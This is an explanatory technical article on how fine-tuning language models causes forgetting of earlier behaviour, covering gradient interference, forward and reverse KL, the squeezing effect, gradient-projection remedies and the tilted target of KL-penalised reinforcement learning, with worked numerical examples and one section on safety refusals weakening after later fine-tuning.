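# Gradient interference between old and new behaviours in fine-tuning

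## What fine-tuning changes and how forgetting is measured

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Developers first pretrain it on a very large and general body of writing, then fine-tune it in further rounds on narrower data, for instance to follow instructions or to refuse dangerous requests. Every round changes the same weights, the billions of numbers that hold what the network has learned, so a round meant to teach one thing can make the model worse at another. Forgetting is the fall in performance on old behaviour (what the model did before the round) caused by training on new behaviour (what the round is meant to teach).

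Which behaviours count as old depends on the round of training. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model in four rounds. The first used thousands of example conversations, the second used reinforcement learning, the third used examples again, and the fourth used reinforcement learning again to make the model more helpful and harmless. In the fourth round, the old behaviours included everything the model had learned in the first three.

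The problem is older than language models. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network 17 addition sums involving the number one, and then 17 involving the number two. French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, recounts that within five trials on the twos, accuracy on the ones had dropped from 100% to 20%. After five more trials it was 1%, and by 15 trials it was zero. French attributed the forgetting to the network's single set of shared weights, which also lets such networks generalise. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) offered a partial remedy called elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to each weight in proportion to an estimate of how much the old task depends on it. With this method, one network could learn several Atari games in turn, whereas agents trained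 with plain gradient descent could never play more than one.

### The model as a policy

Fine-tuning research calls the model a policy, a term from reinforcement learning. The policy is written $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives response $y$ to prompt $x$. A response is a string of tokens (words or fragments of words), and its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. The model before a round of fine-tuning is $\pi_0$.

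Training needs a loss, a number that is low when the model does what the trainer wants. The gradient $\nabla L(\theta)$ lists how fast the loss would rise if each weight rose a little. A gradient step moves every weight the opposite way,

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, \nabla L(\theta),$$

where the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the move. In practice the trainer estimates the gradient on a small batch of prompts. If the step is small enough, the loss on that batch goes down. Nothing in the formula refers to any other prompt, yet the weights it moves also help to compute the responses to all the others.

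### Two ways to fine-tune

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) starts from a dataset $D$ of prompts with example responses and minimises

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

An example to which the model already gives probability 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, while one with probability 0.01 adds 4.6. So the loss is largest on examples the model would rarely have written. Since probabilities sum to one, raising the probability of one response lowers the total probability of all other responses to the same prompt.

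Reinforcement learning (RL) needs no example responses. The model writes its own, a reward function scores them, and training raises the probability of the high-scoring ones. The usual objective, to be maximised, is

$$J_{\text{RL}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_0\big),$$

where $r$ is the reward and the last term, with strength $\tau$, penalises distance from the starting model. (KL is a measure of how far apart two distributions are, defined below.)

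The standard algorithm in this literature is group-relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for a model specialised in mathematics. For each question the current model writes a group of responses, 64 in that work. Each response gets a reward, and from the rewards the algorithm computes an advantage,

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}.$$

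The update raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the rest. A clipping rule removes the incentive to move any token's probability far in one update. *DeepSeekMath* scored responses with a trained reward model. Many later experiments, including those in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), instead use a verifier that returns 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise.

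With 1-or-0 rewards, if half of the 64 responses are right, each right one has an advantage of 1. If only one is right, its advantage is about 7.9, so training strongly reinforces a rare success. If all are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

SFT and GRPO look unlike each other, but *DeepSeekMath* writes both in one form. Leaving aside clipping, the KL penalty and the averaging over tokens, the direction of each update is

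$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \text{source}}\big[\,w(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big].$$

SFT takes its responses from a fixed dataset and always sets the weight $w$ to 1, while GRPO samples responses from the model itself and sets $w$ to the advantage, which can be negative. Any difference in forgetting between the two should therefore come from the source of the responses, their weighting, the KL penalty, or ordinary settings that happen to differ in practice. *DeepSeekMath*, for example, used a learning rate fifty times smaller for GRPO ($10^{-6}$) than for SFT ($5\times10^{-5}$). Comparing one whole recipe with the other does not show which of these causes is responsible.

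Data are on-policy if the current model produced them, and off-policy if they came from anywhere else, such as human writers, a stronger model or an earlier version of the same model. Data can be more or less off-policy. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) trained on correct responses written by the starting model $\pi_0$, a method they call Self-SFT. Such data are on-policy at the first step and become slightly more off-policy with each step, as the model moves away from $\pi_0$. *DeepSeekMath* had earlier reported that this affects performance on the new task. Training on correct samples from $\pi_0$ did about as well early on as training on correct samples from the current model, but fell behind later, when the two models differed more.

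*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) points out that on-policy training samples from the model, so it learns only from outputs to which the model already gives non-negligible probability. This keeps updates modest, but if the model never produces a right answer, there is nothing to reinforce. An off-policy example can supply that answer immediately.

### KL divergence in two directions

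The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two distributions $p$ and $q$ over responses is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y)\,\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}.$$

The KL divergence KL($p$ ‖ $q$) is zero when $p$ and $q$ are identical and positive otherwise, and swapping them changes its value. If a target distribution describes how the model should respond, forward KL is KL(target ‖ model), which averages over responses drawn from the target. Reverse KL is KL(model ‖ target), which averages over responses drawn from the model. Much of the theory of forgetting relies on treating SFT as minimising forward KL and KL-penalised RL as minimising reverse KL.

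Take a prompt with three possible responses. A is an old behaviour worth keeping, B is the new behaviour, and C is a poor answer. The target gives them probabilities 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01. Here are three imperfect models, with natural logarithms throughout:

| Model | A, B, C | Forward KL(target ‖ model) | Reverse KL(model ‖ target) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreads evenly | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.91 |
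| Nearly always A | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.57 | 0.62 |
| Nearly always B | 0.01, 0.98, 0.01 | 1.62 | 0.64 |

Forward KL is lowest for the model that spreads its probability evenly. The model that nearly always answers A scores badly because of B. The target gives B a probability of 0.49 and the model gives it 0.01, which contributes $0.49 \log 49 \approx 1.91$, and the other terms subtract only 0.34. Forward KL heavily penalises a model for rarely giving an answer that the target gives often, but it only lightly penalises the even model for giving the poor answer a third of the time.

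Reverse KL reverses the ranking. The probability that the even model puts on C now adds $\tfrac13 \log\tfrac{0.333}{0.01} \approx 1.17$ to its score, because reverse KL heavily penalises responses that the target almost never gives. Missing B adds almost nothing directly to the second model's score, because the sum weights each response by the model's own probability and this model rarely produces B. The last row is worrying because that model has learned the new behaviour and lost the old one, yet its reverse KL is within 0.02 of the score of the model that kept A and never learned B.

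A mode is a region of responses that holds much of a distribution's probability; A and B are the target's two modes here. People call forward KL mode-covering and reverse KL mode-seeking. Chen and colleagues report language-model experiments in which mode-seeking methods forgot less, contrary to what they describe as the conventional wisdom. The labels describe which imperfect model scores best under each direction, not which model a run of gradient steps from $\pi_0$ will reach. A model flexible enough to match the target exactly brings both directions to zero at the same point.

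Papers also use these names differently. Shenfeld and colleagues use "forward KL" for $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, which measures how far the trained model has moved from its starting point. This quantity doesn't involve a target, so it can be large even when the model matches its target perfectly.

### Gain and drop

Most experiments report two numbers. Write $\mathcal{A}(\pi, T)$ for the accuracy of policy $\pi$ on task $T$, and $\pi_{\text{end}}$ for the model after training. Chen and colleagues define the gain on the new task and the drop on $M$ other tasks $T'_1,\dots,T'_M$ as

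$$\text{gain} = \mathcal{A}(\pi_{\text{end}}, T) - \mathcal{A}(\pi_0, T), \qquad \text{drop} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\big[\mathcal{A}(\pi_0, T'_j) - \mathcal{A}(\pi_{\text{end}}, T'_j)\big].$$

The drop in old-task performance should be reported together with new-task performance, because a model that learned nothing has a drop of zero. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore train dozens of models at different settings and compare the best retention each method achieves at each level of new-task performance.

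The measured drop in performance on old tasks depends heavily on which tasks are averaged. Researchers can't list everything a language model could do before fine-tuning, so they pick benchmarks to stand in for it. Shenfeld and colleagues used six, covering common sense, truthfulness, general knowledge, instruction following and coding. Chen and colleagues trained on one of three tasks and tested on the other two, plus a mathematics set and two safety sets. If a model stopped refusing harmful requests, that change would affect the second average but might not affect the first.

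In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model dropped an average of 5.6 points on their chosen tasks after SFT on instruction following. Its win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended chat not included in that average, fell 14 points, from 36.5% to 22.5%.

Averaging also hides losses inside a single benchmark. If a model forgets one fact and learns another, its accuracy doesn't change. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts the questions that go from right to wrong separately from those that go from wrong to right. The fall in accuracy is only the difference between the two counts. The paper also corrects for guessing, because two models that both guess at random on four-option questions would show 19% of items going from right to wrong with no knowledge lost.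 Across the instruction-tuned models tested, forgetting was low to moderate overall but much higher on questions about culture and general knowledge. Many mathematics questions went from wrong to right, so a test suite made mostly of mathematics would have shown an improvement.

Even a well-measured drop in performance does not prove that the knowledge is gone. French describes early experiments in which networks that failed every old item could often relearn the whole set very quickly. Harmon and colleagues caution that what their measure counts as forgetting may be a failure to elicit knowledge the model still has.

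### Refusals as old behaviour

Safety training fits the same scheme. A model learns to refuse harmful requests in one round of fine-tuning, and a customer may then train it further on something unrelated. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a sequence of two tasks, with safety as the old task and the customer's data as the new one. The customer's loss contains no term for refusals, so it does nothing to preserve them. Forgetting is usually measured as a rise in the attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts that draw an unsafe response. Alssum and colleagues found such a rise in 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and Mistral models after training on school mathematics, film-review sentiment or code.

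The comparison holds best when the new data are harmless, as in *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), where the training set has neither harmful content nor examples of refusal. Mixing in harmful examples makes the new task directly contradict the old one, so a model that starts complying has at least partly learned to do so from the new data.

### Forgetting without a list of old tasks

Another definition of forgetting doesn't rely on chosen benchmarks. In *Forgetting Is Everywhere*, Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025) consider a learner that trains on data drawn from its own predictions. These data contain nothing new to the learner, so its predictions should stay the same on average. If they don't, the update has destroyed information. The authors call their measure the propensity to forget, and define it as the divergence between the learner's predictions before these simulated updates and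 its average predictions after them.

Under this definition, an exact Bayesian learner never forgets, however much its parameters change. Gradient descent does forget, even on a single task with a fixed data distribution. Sanati and colleagues also found that training was most efficient with a moderate amount of forgetting, so a propensity of zero is not obviously the right goal. They are right to object to accuracy-based measures, since a model's behaviour can change considerably before any test score does. But their experiments used simple settings, such as shallow networks and an agent balancing a pole, and a developer could not determine whether the refusals survived from a single divergence over all of a learner's predictions. Someone would still have to choose the old tasks and test the model on them.

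## What gradient interference is and when it damages old behaviour

Gradient interference is the change in loss on old data caused by a training step on new data. It happens because old and new behaviours share weights. It is harmful when the old loss goes up, and the gradients of the old and new losses are enough to estimate its sign and size.

Write $L_{\text{old}}$ for the loss on an old task and $L_{\text{new}}$ for the loss in the current round of fine-tuning, with gradients $g_{\text{old}}$ and $g_{\text{new}}$ at the current weights $\theta$. A training step moves the weights to $\theta - \eta\, g_{\text{new}}$. If the step is small, each weight changes the old loss by its slope times the distance it moved, and adding these up gives

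$$L_{\text{old}}(\theta - \eta\, g_{\text{new}}) - L_{\text{old}}(\theta) \approx -\eta\; g_{\text{old}} \cdot g_{\text{new}}.$$

The step lowers both losses when the inner product $g_{\text{old}} \cdot g_{\text{new}}$ is positive, and raises the old loss when it is negative. In *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection*, Singh, Dhaulakhandi and colleagues (2026) call the first case synergy and use "interference" only for the second.

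Suppose a model has only two weights, with $g_{\text{old}} = (1, 0)$, $g_{\text{new}} = (-0.5, 1)$ and $\eta = 0.1$. The inner product is $-0.5$, so the old loss rises by 0.05, while the new loss falls by about $0.1 \times 1.25 = 0.125$. All the damage comes from the first weight, which the step raises by 0.05, helping the new task and hurting the old one. The second weight moves twice as far, but the old loss has no slope in that direction.

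Papers often report the cosine similarity of two gradients, which is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths. In this example it is $-0.45$. It depends only on the angle between the gradients, not on their lengths. If $g_{\text{old}}$ were $(0.01, 0)$, the cosine would still be $-0.45$, but the old loss would rise by only 0.0005. The angle is useful for comparing layers or models of different sizes, but how much a step raises the old loss depends on the inner product and the learning rate.

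Interference also differs from forgetting, which concerns performance after the whole round rather than the loss after one step. A round can take thousands of steps, and some may undo the harm done by others. Performance can also stay the same while the loss rises. If the probability of a correct answer falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the loss on it rises by 0.41, but a model that always gives its most likely answer will still be right. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, measure the effect of later training as backward transfer, the change in accuracy on an earlier task between the end of its own training and the end of the whole sequence. A negative value means forgetting.

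### When the old task is already at its minimum

The inner product is a poor guide when the model has learned the old task perfectly. At a minimum of $L_{\text{old}}$ the gradient is zero, so its inner product with every possible update is zero and the formula predicts no damage. But moving away from a minimum usually does raise the loss. The damage comes from curvature, which appears in the next term of the expansion,

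$$\tfrac12\, \eta^2\; g_{\text{new}}^\top H_{\text{old}}\; g_{\text{new}}.$$

$H_{\text{old}}$ is the Hessian of the old loss, a matrix of how fast each slope changes as each weight moves. The term containing $H_{\text{old}}$ is never negative at a minimum of the old loss.

This example uses the same $g_{\text{new}}$ and $\eta$ as before but starts at the old task's minimum, where the old loss has curvature 4 along the first weight and none along the second. The first step raises the old loss by only 0.005, but it moves the weights to a point where the old gradient is $(0.2, 0)$. The inner product for the second step is therefore $-0.1$, and after that step the old loss is 0.02 above its minimum. If the new gradient stays the same, ten steps raise the old loss by 0.5, a hundred times as much as one step.

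In this example, measuring the inner product only at the start of fine-tuning would miss the conflict, because curvature creates it as training proceeds. Halving the learning rate for a fixed number of steps would quarter the damage, but also halve the distance travelled towards the new task.

### Forgetting as interference energy

Störk (2026), in *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning*, derives an exact formula for a restricted kind of model. The network turns each input $x$ into a vector of features $\phi(x)$, and these features are frozen. Training changes only a final layer of weights $w$, whose output is $w^\top \phi(x)$. The loss is half the squared error, and the model has already learned old task A as well as possible. If learning new task B then moves the weights by $\Delta$ in total, the loss on A rises by

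$$\tfrac12\, \Delta^\top \Sigma_A\, \Delta, \qquad \Sigma_A = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim A}\big[\phi(x)\,\phi(x)^\top\big].$$

The output on an old input $x$ changes by $\Delta^\top \phi(x)$, and the formula is half the average square of that change. Störk calls this quantity the interference energy. The matrix $\Sigma_A$ describes which feature directions the old inputs activate and how strongly. The interference energy depends on where training ended, not on the path it took.

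Let $\Sigma_A = \mathrm{diag}(4, 0)$, so that old inputs activate the first feature and never the second. Three updates then have very different costs:

| Total update $\Delta$ | Distance moved | Rise in old loss |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 2 |
| (0, 3) | 3 | 0 |
| (0.5, 3) | 3.04 | 0.5 |

The update (0.5, 3) moves the weights about three times as far as (1, 0) but does a quarter of the damage. Reversing an update does not change the damage, so (−1, 0) also raises the old task's loss by 2, because that loss is already at its minimum.

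An update causes no forgetting exactly when $\Sigma_A \Delta = 0$, meaning that it moves the weights only along directions the old inputs never activate. Training can reach the best weights for task B without forgetting if they differ from the old weights only along such directions. If both tasks activate the same direction and need different weights on it, no single set of weights is best for both. In one of Störk's simulations of this kind, ordinary training raised the old loss by 13.94. Restricting training to directions the old inputs never activate kept the old loss below $10^{-17}$ but left an error of 13.94 on the new task. When Störk varied the overlap between two simulated tasks, the best compromise had half the total error of either fully learning the new task or fully preserving the old one.

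The formula predicts forgetting accurately where its assumptions hold. On small digit-recognition tasks with frozen random features, its predictions had a correlation of 0.999 with measured forgetting. When training also changed the features, the correlation was about 0.93 to 0.95 in shallow networks and as low as 0.2 to 0.4 in deeper ones. Fine-tuning all the weights of a language model is much closer to the deep case. Störk counts parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains small added modules, as a frozen-feature setting, but a module in an early layer changes the features that all later layers receive.

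A more general version covers any smooth loss and any network:

$$L_{\text{old}}(\theta + \Delta) - L_{\text{old}}(\theta) = g_{\text{old}} \cdot \Delta + \tfrac12\, \Delta^\top \bar H_{\text{old}}\, \Delta.$$

Here $\bar H_{\text{old}}$ is the Hessian averaged along the straight line from the old weights to the new ones, weighted towards earlier points. The inner product returns as the first term because a language model is rarely at the exact minimum of every old task. Using this average brought Störk's correlation back to 1.00 at every depth tested, as expected, because the equation is an identity. But computing the average requires the final weights, so it can only explain forgetting after training, not forecast it.

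Störk also gives a version that doesn't involve weights. If the loss is the one used in SFT and the starting model's probabilities match the old data, forgetting equals $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$ averaged over old prompts. The model therefore forgets nothing if its responses to old prompts keep the same probabilities, however far the weights move. Some forgetting is unavoidable only where the two tasks require different outputs for the same input. For a language model trained on four domains of text in turn, Störk estimated the unavoidable part at no more than 0.005 per token, while the observed rise in loss was 0.16 to 0.40. At least 97% of that forgetting was therefore avoidable in principle.

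### How an update on one prompt moves the answers to another

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, follow a single update from the prompt that caused it to the answers on a different prompt. A language model first computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. Suppose one training step on prompt $x_{\text{new}}$ with target $y_{\text{new}}$ moves the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta'$. For answers one token long, the chain rule gives

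$$\log \pi_{\theta'}(\cdot \mid x_{\text{old}}) - \log \pi_{\theta}(\cdot \mid x_{\text{old}}) \approx -\eta\; \mathcal{A}(x_{\text{old}})\; \mathcal{K}(x_{\text{old}}, x_{\text{new}})\; \mathcal{G}(x_{\text{new}}, y_{\text{new}}).$$

The factors are easiest to read from right to left. $\mathcal{G}$ is the gradient of the new loss with respect to the logits. In SFT it equals the model's probabilities minus a vector with 1 for the target and 0 elsewhere. If the model gives the target a probability of 0.01, the target's entry is $-0.99$. At a probability of 0.98 the entry is $-0.02$, so the gradient on the target's logit is about fifty times weaker.

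The kernel $\mathcal{K}$ determines how far this push carries over to the other prompt. It equals $J(x_{\text{old}})\,J(x_{\text{new}})^\top$, where $J(x)$ is the matrix of derivatives of every logit on prompt $x$ with respect to every weight. The kernel is zero if the two prompts' logits depend on separate weights. $\mathcal{A}$ subtracts a weighted average from the change, which keeps the probabilities summing to one. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) shows the kernel's effect on handwritten digits. One large step on an image of a 4 also raised the probability of the label "4" for an image of a 9, but hardly affected the predictions for an image of a 0.

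The kernel is closely related to the inner product. The gradient of the loss on one example is $J^\top \mathcal{G}$, so

$$g_{\text{old}} \cdot g_{\text{new}} = \mathcal{G}_{\text{old}}^\top\; \mathcal{K}(x_{\text{old}}, x_{\text{new}})\; \mathcal{G}_{\text{new}}.$$

An inner product of zero can therefore have different causes. If the kernel is zero, the probabilities of the old answers do not change to first order. If $\mathcal{G}_{\text{old}}$ is zero because the model already matches the old data, some old answers can still become more likely and others less. These changes cancel in the average loss, so the loss rises only through curvature.

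For longer responses, the effects of all the tokens in the training response add up, and each token has its own kernel. This quickly becomes impractical to compute, because with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the kernel for one pair of token positions has 2.5 billion entries. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which studies why models refuse harmless requests, therefore analysed only the first token of each response, and still had to approximate the kernel to avoid running out of GPU memory.

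Ren instead tested the theory's consequences by fine-tuning models of 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preferred responses from dialogue datasets and tracking the probability of other responses to the same prompts. Rephrasings of the training response became more likely at first and less likely later, while scrambled sentences became less likely from the start. In Ren's explanation, the kernel raises the probability of similar responses while the model is still learning the target. As the target becomes likely, $\mathcal{G}$ shrinks and this effect weakens, until the downward pressure from probabilities having to sum to one outweighs it. An old answer that resembles the new one could therefore seem safe early in training but become less likely later.

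Answers to other training questions kept gaining probability, even on prompts where they made no sense. Ren suggests this may cause some hallucinations. The account assumes that one example's relative influence on others stays fairly stable during training. Ren measured this directly on digit images, but for language models the evidence is that the predicted trends appeared.

### The squeezing effect

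RL and preference training, unlike SFT, also lower the probability of some responses, and this can harm answers that were not part of the update. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect.

In a simple model with fixed features, pushing down a response $y$ with a step of size $\eta$ lowers its logit by $\eta\,(1 - \pi(y))$ and raises the logit of every other response $i$ by $\eta\,\pi(i)$. The response that was already most likely gets the largest boost. Here is one such update on four possible responses, with an unrealistically large step of $\eta = 1$ to make the effect visible:

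| Response | Probability before | Change in logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 0.90 | +0.90 | 0.957 |
| Second | 0.07 | +0.07 | 0.032 |
| Third | 0.02 | +0.02 | 0.009 |
| Pushed down | 0.01 | −0.99 | 0.002 |

The pushed-down response had very little probability to lose, so about 85% of what the top response gained came from the second and third responses, even though their logits went up. If the second response was an old behaviour worth keeping, it has lost more than half its probability to an update meant to change something else. According to Ren, the effect gets worse when the pushed-down response was already unlikely and when the model was already confident in one answer. The kernel can then spread the damage to similar prompts.

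Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of responses, raising the probability of the preferred one and lowering that of the rejected one. When the pairs come from a fixed dataset, long training can make even the preferred responses less likely. Ren and Sutherland use squeezing to explain this.

When two responses to the same prompt are each one token long, the squeezing cancels, because the upward and downward pushes have equal and opposite effects on every other logit. Ren accepts this but points out that longer responses soon diverge, after which the model is predicting the next token from different preceding words and the pushes no longer cancel. In a toy model with 16 tokens, upward pushes alone flattened the model's distributions, whereas paired pushes made them more peaked. Those sequences were random, so the experiment supports the mechanism but doesn't show how large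 the effect is in real preference data.

Other work also traces the problem to the downward push. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that take images and text, attributes the problem to rejected answers that were already easy to reject. The loss on such a pair is small, but the rejected answer can still produce a large and noisy gradient. In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo and colleagues attribute squeezing to curvature, because downward pushes make errors grow fastest in the directions where the loss curves most. They discourage high curvature by adding a small perturbation to the output layer during training.

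On-policy training should suffer less from squeezing because it rarely pushes down very unlikely tokens, but it can still be affected. GRPO pushes down the whole of a wrong response, including any correct steps, and Ren reports that pushing down those steps can make the model worse.

### Projecting the gradient

If a negative inner product does the damage, one remedy is to remove the part of the step that causes it. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato did this in 2017 with Gradient Episodic Memory (GEM). GEM keeps some examples from every old task and, before each step, computes the gradient on each task's stored examples. If the new gradient has no negative inner product with any of these, training proceeds as usual. Otherwise GEM replaces it with the nearest vector that satisfies the condition. With a single old task in conflict, that vector is

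$$\tilde g = g_{\text{new}} - \frac{g_{\text{new}} \cdot g_{\text{old}}}{\|g_{\text{old}}\|^2}\; g_{\text{old}}.$$

In the first example above, $(-0.5, 1)$ becomes $(0, 1)$. To first order, the old loss now stays the same instead of rising by 0.05, and the new loss falls by 0.1 instead of 0.125.

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato tested GEM on 20 digit-recognition tasks, each with the digits rotated by a different amount. After one pass through each task's data, backward transfer was −8 percentage points with ordinary training and +5 with GEM. After five passes, it was −40 with ordinary training and −2 with GEM. GEM prevented most of the forgetting, but its small gain on old tasks became a small loss with longer training.

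GEM depends on the steps being small and on the stored examples being representative. Singh and colleagues prove that if an old task's gradient is a combination of the stored directions, removing those directions from the step leaves damage only of order $\eta^2$. Curvature can still cause damage of that order. In the first example, if the old loss also had curvature 4 along the second weight, the projected step would raise the old loss by 0.02. At an exact minimum the old gradient is zero, so every step passes GEM's test. GEM recomputes the old gradients at each step, so it can detect the conflict once the weights have moved, but a method that stores gradients once and reuses them cannot.

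The guarantee also doesn't cover behaviours outside the store. If a developer stores gradients for mathematics and coding, refusals are protected only if their gradients happen to lie in the same directions. The source of the stored gradients matters too. Störk found that gradients from old training data also protect the noise a model has memorised, and that gradients from held-out data worked better.

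Projection can also remove useful parts of an update. Orthogonal Gradient Descent removes every component along the stored directions, including those that would have helped the old tasks. In Störk's experiment on digits in five rotations, this kind of projection eliminated forgetting, but its average accuracy was 68.4%, below the 71.4% of ordinary training. Projecting only where tasks conflicted reached 77.1%. Replay, which mixes stored old examples into the new training, did best with 79.5%.

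The selective method that Singh and colleagues propose tries to avoid this overprotection. It stores up to 200 past gradients and finds the highest cosine similarity between the new gradient and a random sample of them. Above an upper threshold it takes the step unchanged, in a middle range it projects, and below a lower threshold it discards the step. On five digit tasks learned in sequence, the final accuracies show the trade-off:

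| Method | First task | Fifth task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.4% | 91.0% |
| Orthogonal Gradient Descent | 99.9% | 42.7% |
| Selective projection | 93.6% | 86.8% |

Even so, an older method that penalises changes to important weights stayed above 92% on all five tasks. On a second benchmark, selective projection retained the first task barely better than ordinary training (76.0% against 75.7%).

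The selection rule is also flawed because it checks the highest sampled cosine. Singh and colleagues argue that an accepted step is safe because even the lowest sampled cosine is non-negative, but a high maximum doesn't guarantee that. Suppose the stored gradients are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ and the new gradient is again $(-0.5, 1)$. The cosines are $-0.45$ and $0.89$. With an upper threshold of 0.85, within the range the experiments used, the method would accept the whole step, and the loss on the task with gradient $(1, 0)$ would rise by the same 0.05 as with no protection.

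Storing protected directions becomes a problem for large models. New learning can't use any direction that is protected. When Störk simulated features that drift during training, a method that never revised its stored directions kept adding slightly changed copies of old ones until they filled all 60 dimensions and the model could learn nothing more. Re-estimating the directions kept the number at about four. Stored directions also use a lot of memory. At two bytes per weight, one gradient of a 7-billion-parameter model takes 14 gigabytes, and 200 take 2.8 terabytes. GEM instead stores examples and recomputes their gradients, which needs far less memory but adds a gradient computation for every old task at every step.

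## How supervised and reinforcement fine-tuning relate to the two directions of KL

The inner product of two gradients predicts how one small training step affects an old task. The distribution over responses that optimizes the training objective helps show where thousands of steps are heading. For SFT, and for RL with a KL penalty, this distribution can be derived exactly for each training prompt.

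### The target of supervised fine-tuning

Take one prompt, and let $p(y)$ be the distribution that supplies its example responses, such as a group of human writers or a stronger model. Adding and subtracting $\sum_y p(y)\log p(y)$ splits the SFT loss in two:

$$-\sum_y p(y)\log\pi_\theta(y) = \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{\pi_\theta(y)} - \sum_y p(y)\log p(y) = \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi_\theta) + H(p).$$

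$H(p)$ is the entropy of $p$, a measure of how varied the examples are. Training can't change it, so minimising the SFT loss means minimising forward KL, with the example supplier's distribution $p$ as the target. If the supplier gives two answers equally often, the lowest possible loss is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, which the model reaches when it also gives each answer half the time.

Chen and colleagues call the target the optimal policy. In their SFT runs, it was the set of correct responses from a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which contains no information about how the smaller model used to answer. If $p$ assigns zero probability to an old answer, the loss is lowest when the smaller model does too.

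### The target of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

The RL objective is $J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$. To find its target, multiply each starting probability by $\exp(r/\tau)$ and rescale so that the results sum to one:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\tau}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\tau}.$$

This is the tilted target. Taking logarithms gives $r(y) = \tau\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + \tau\log Z$, and substituting that for the reward gives

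$$J(\pi) = \tau\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\Big] + \tau\log Z - \tau\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\Big] = \tau\log Z - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

Because $Z$ depends only on the starting model and the reward, maximising $J$ means minimising reverse KL to $\pi^*$. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat the starting model as a prior, the reward as evidence and $\pi^*$ as the posterior.

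Suppose a model gives three answers with probabilities 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. The first two are correct and earn a reward of 1, and the third earns 0. With $\tau = 0.5$, each correct answer's probability is multiplied by $e^2 \approx 7.39$, so the three weights are 3.69, 0.74 and 0.40. Dividing by their sum, 4.83, gives the second row of this table:

| Penalty strength | First answer (correct) | Second answer (correct) | Third answer (wrong) |
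|---|---|---|---|
| $\tau = 2$ | 0.59 | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| $\tau = 0.5$ | 0.76 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| $\tau = 0.1$ | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.00003 |

At $\tau = 0.5$ the target scores $J = 0.79$. A model that always gives the first answer is never wrong, but it scores only 0.65 because the penalty for dropping the other answers is larger than the extra reward.

The first answer stays five times as likely as the second in every row. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, derive the general rule:

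$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \log\frac{\pi_0(y_1)}{\pi_0(y_2)} + \frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\tau}.$$

Two answers with equal rewards keep their starting ratio of probabilities, whatever $\tau$ is. When $\tau$ is small, even a small difference in reward can change that ratio enormously. With $\tau = 0.001$, a difference of 0.1 multiplies the ratio by $e^{100}$, or about $10^{43}$.

So a model that matches the tilted target can still forget old behaviour. Suppose an old way of answering has probability 0.9 and reward 0, while a new way has probability 0.1 and reward 1. With $\tau = 0.5$, the target gives the old way a probability of 0.55. With $\tau = 0.05$, the value Chen and colleagues used, that probability falls to about two in a hundred million.

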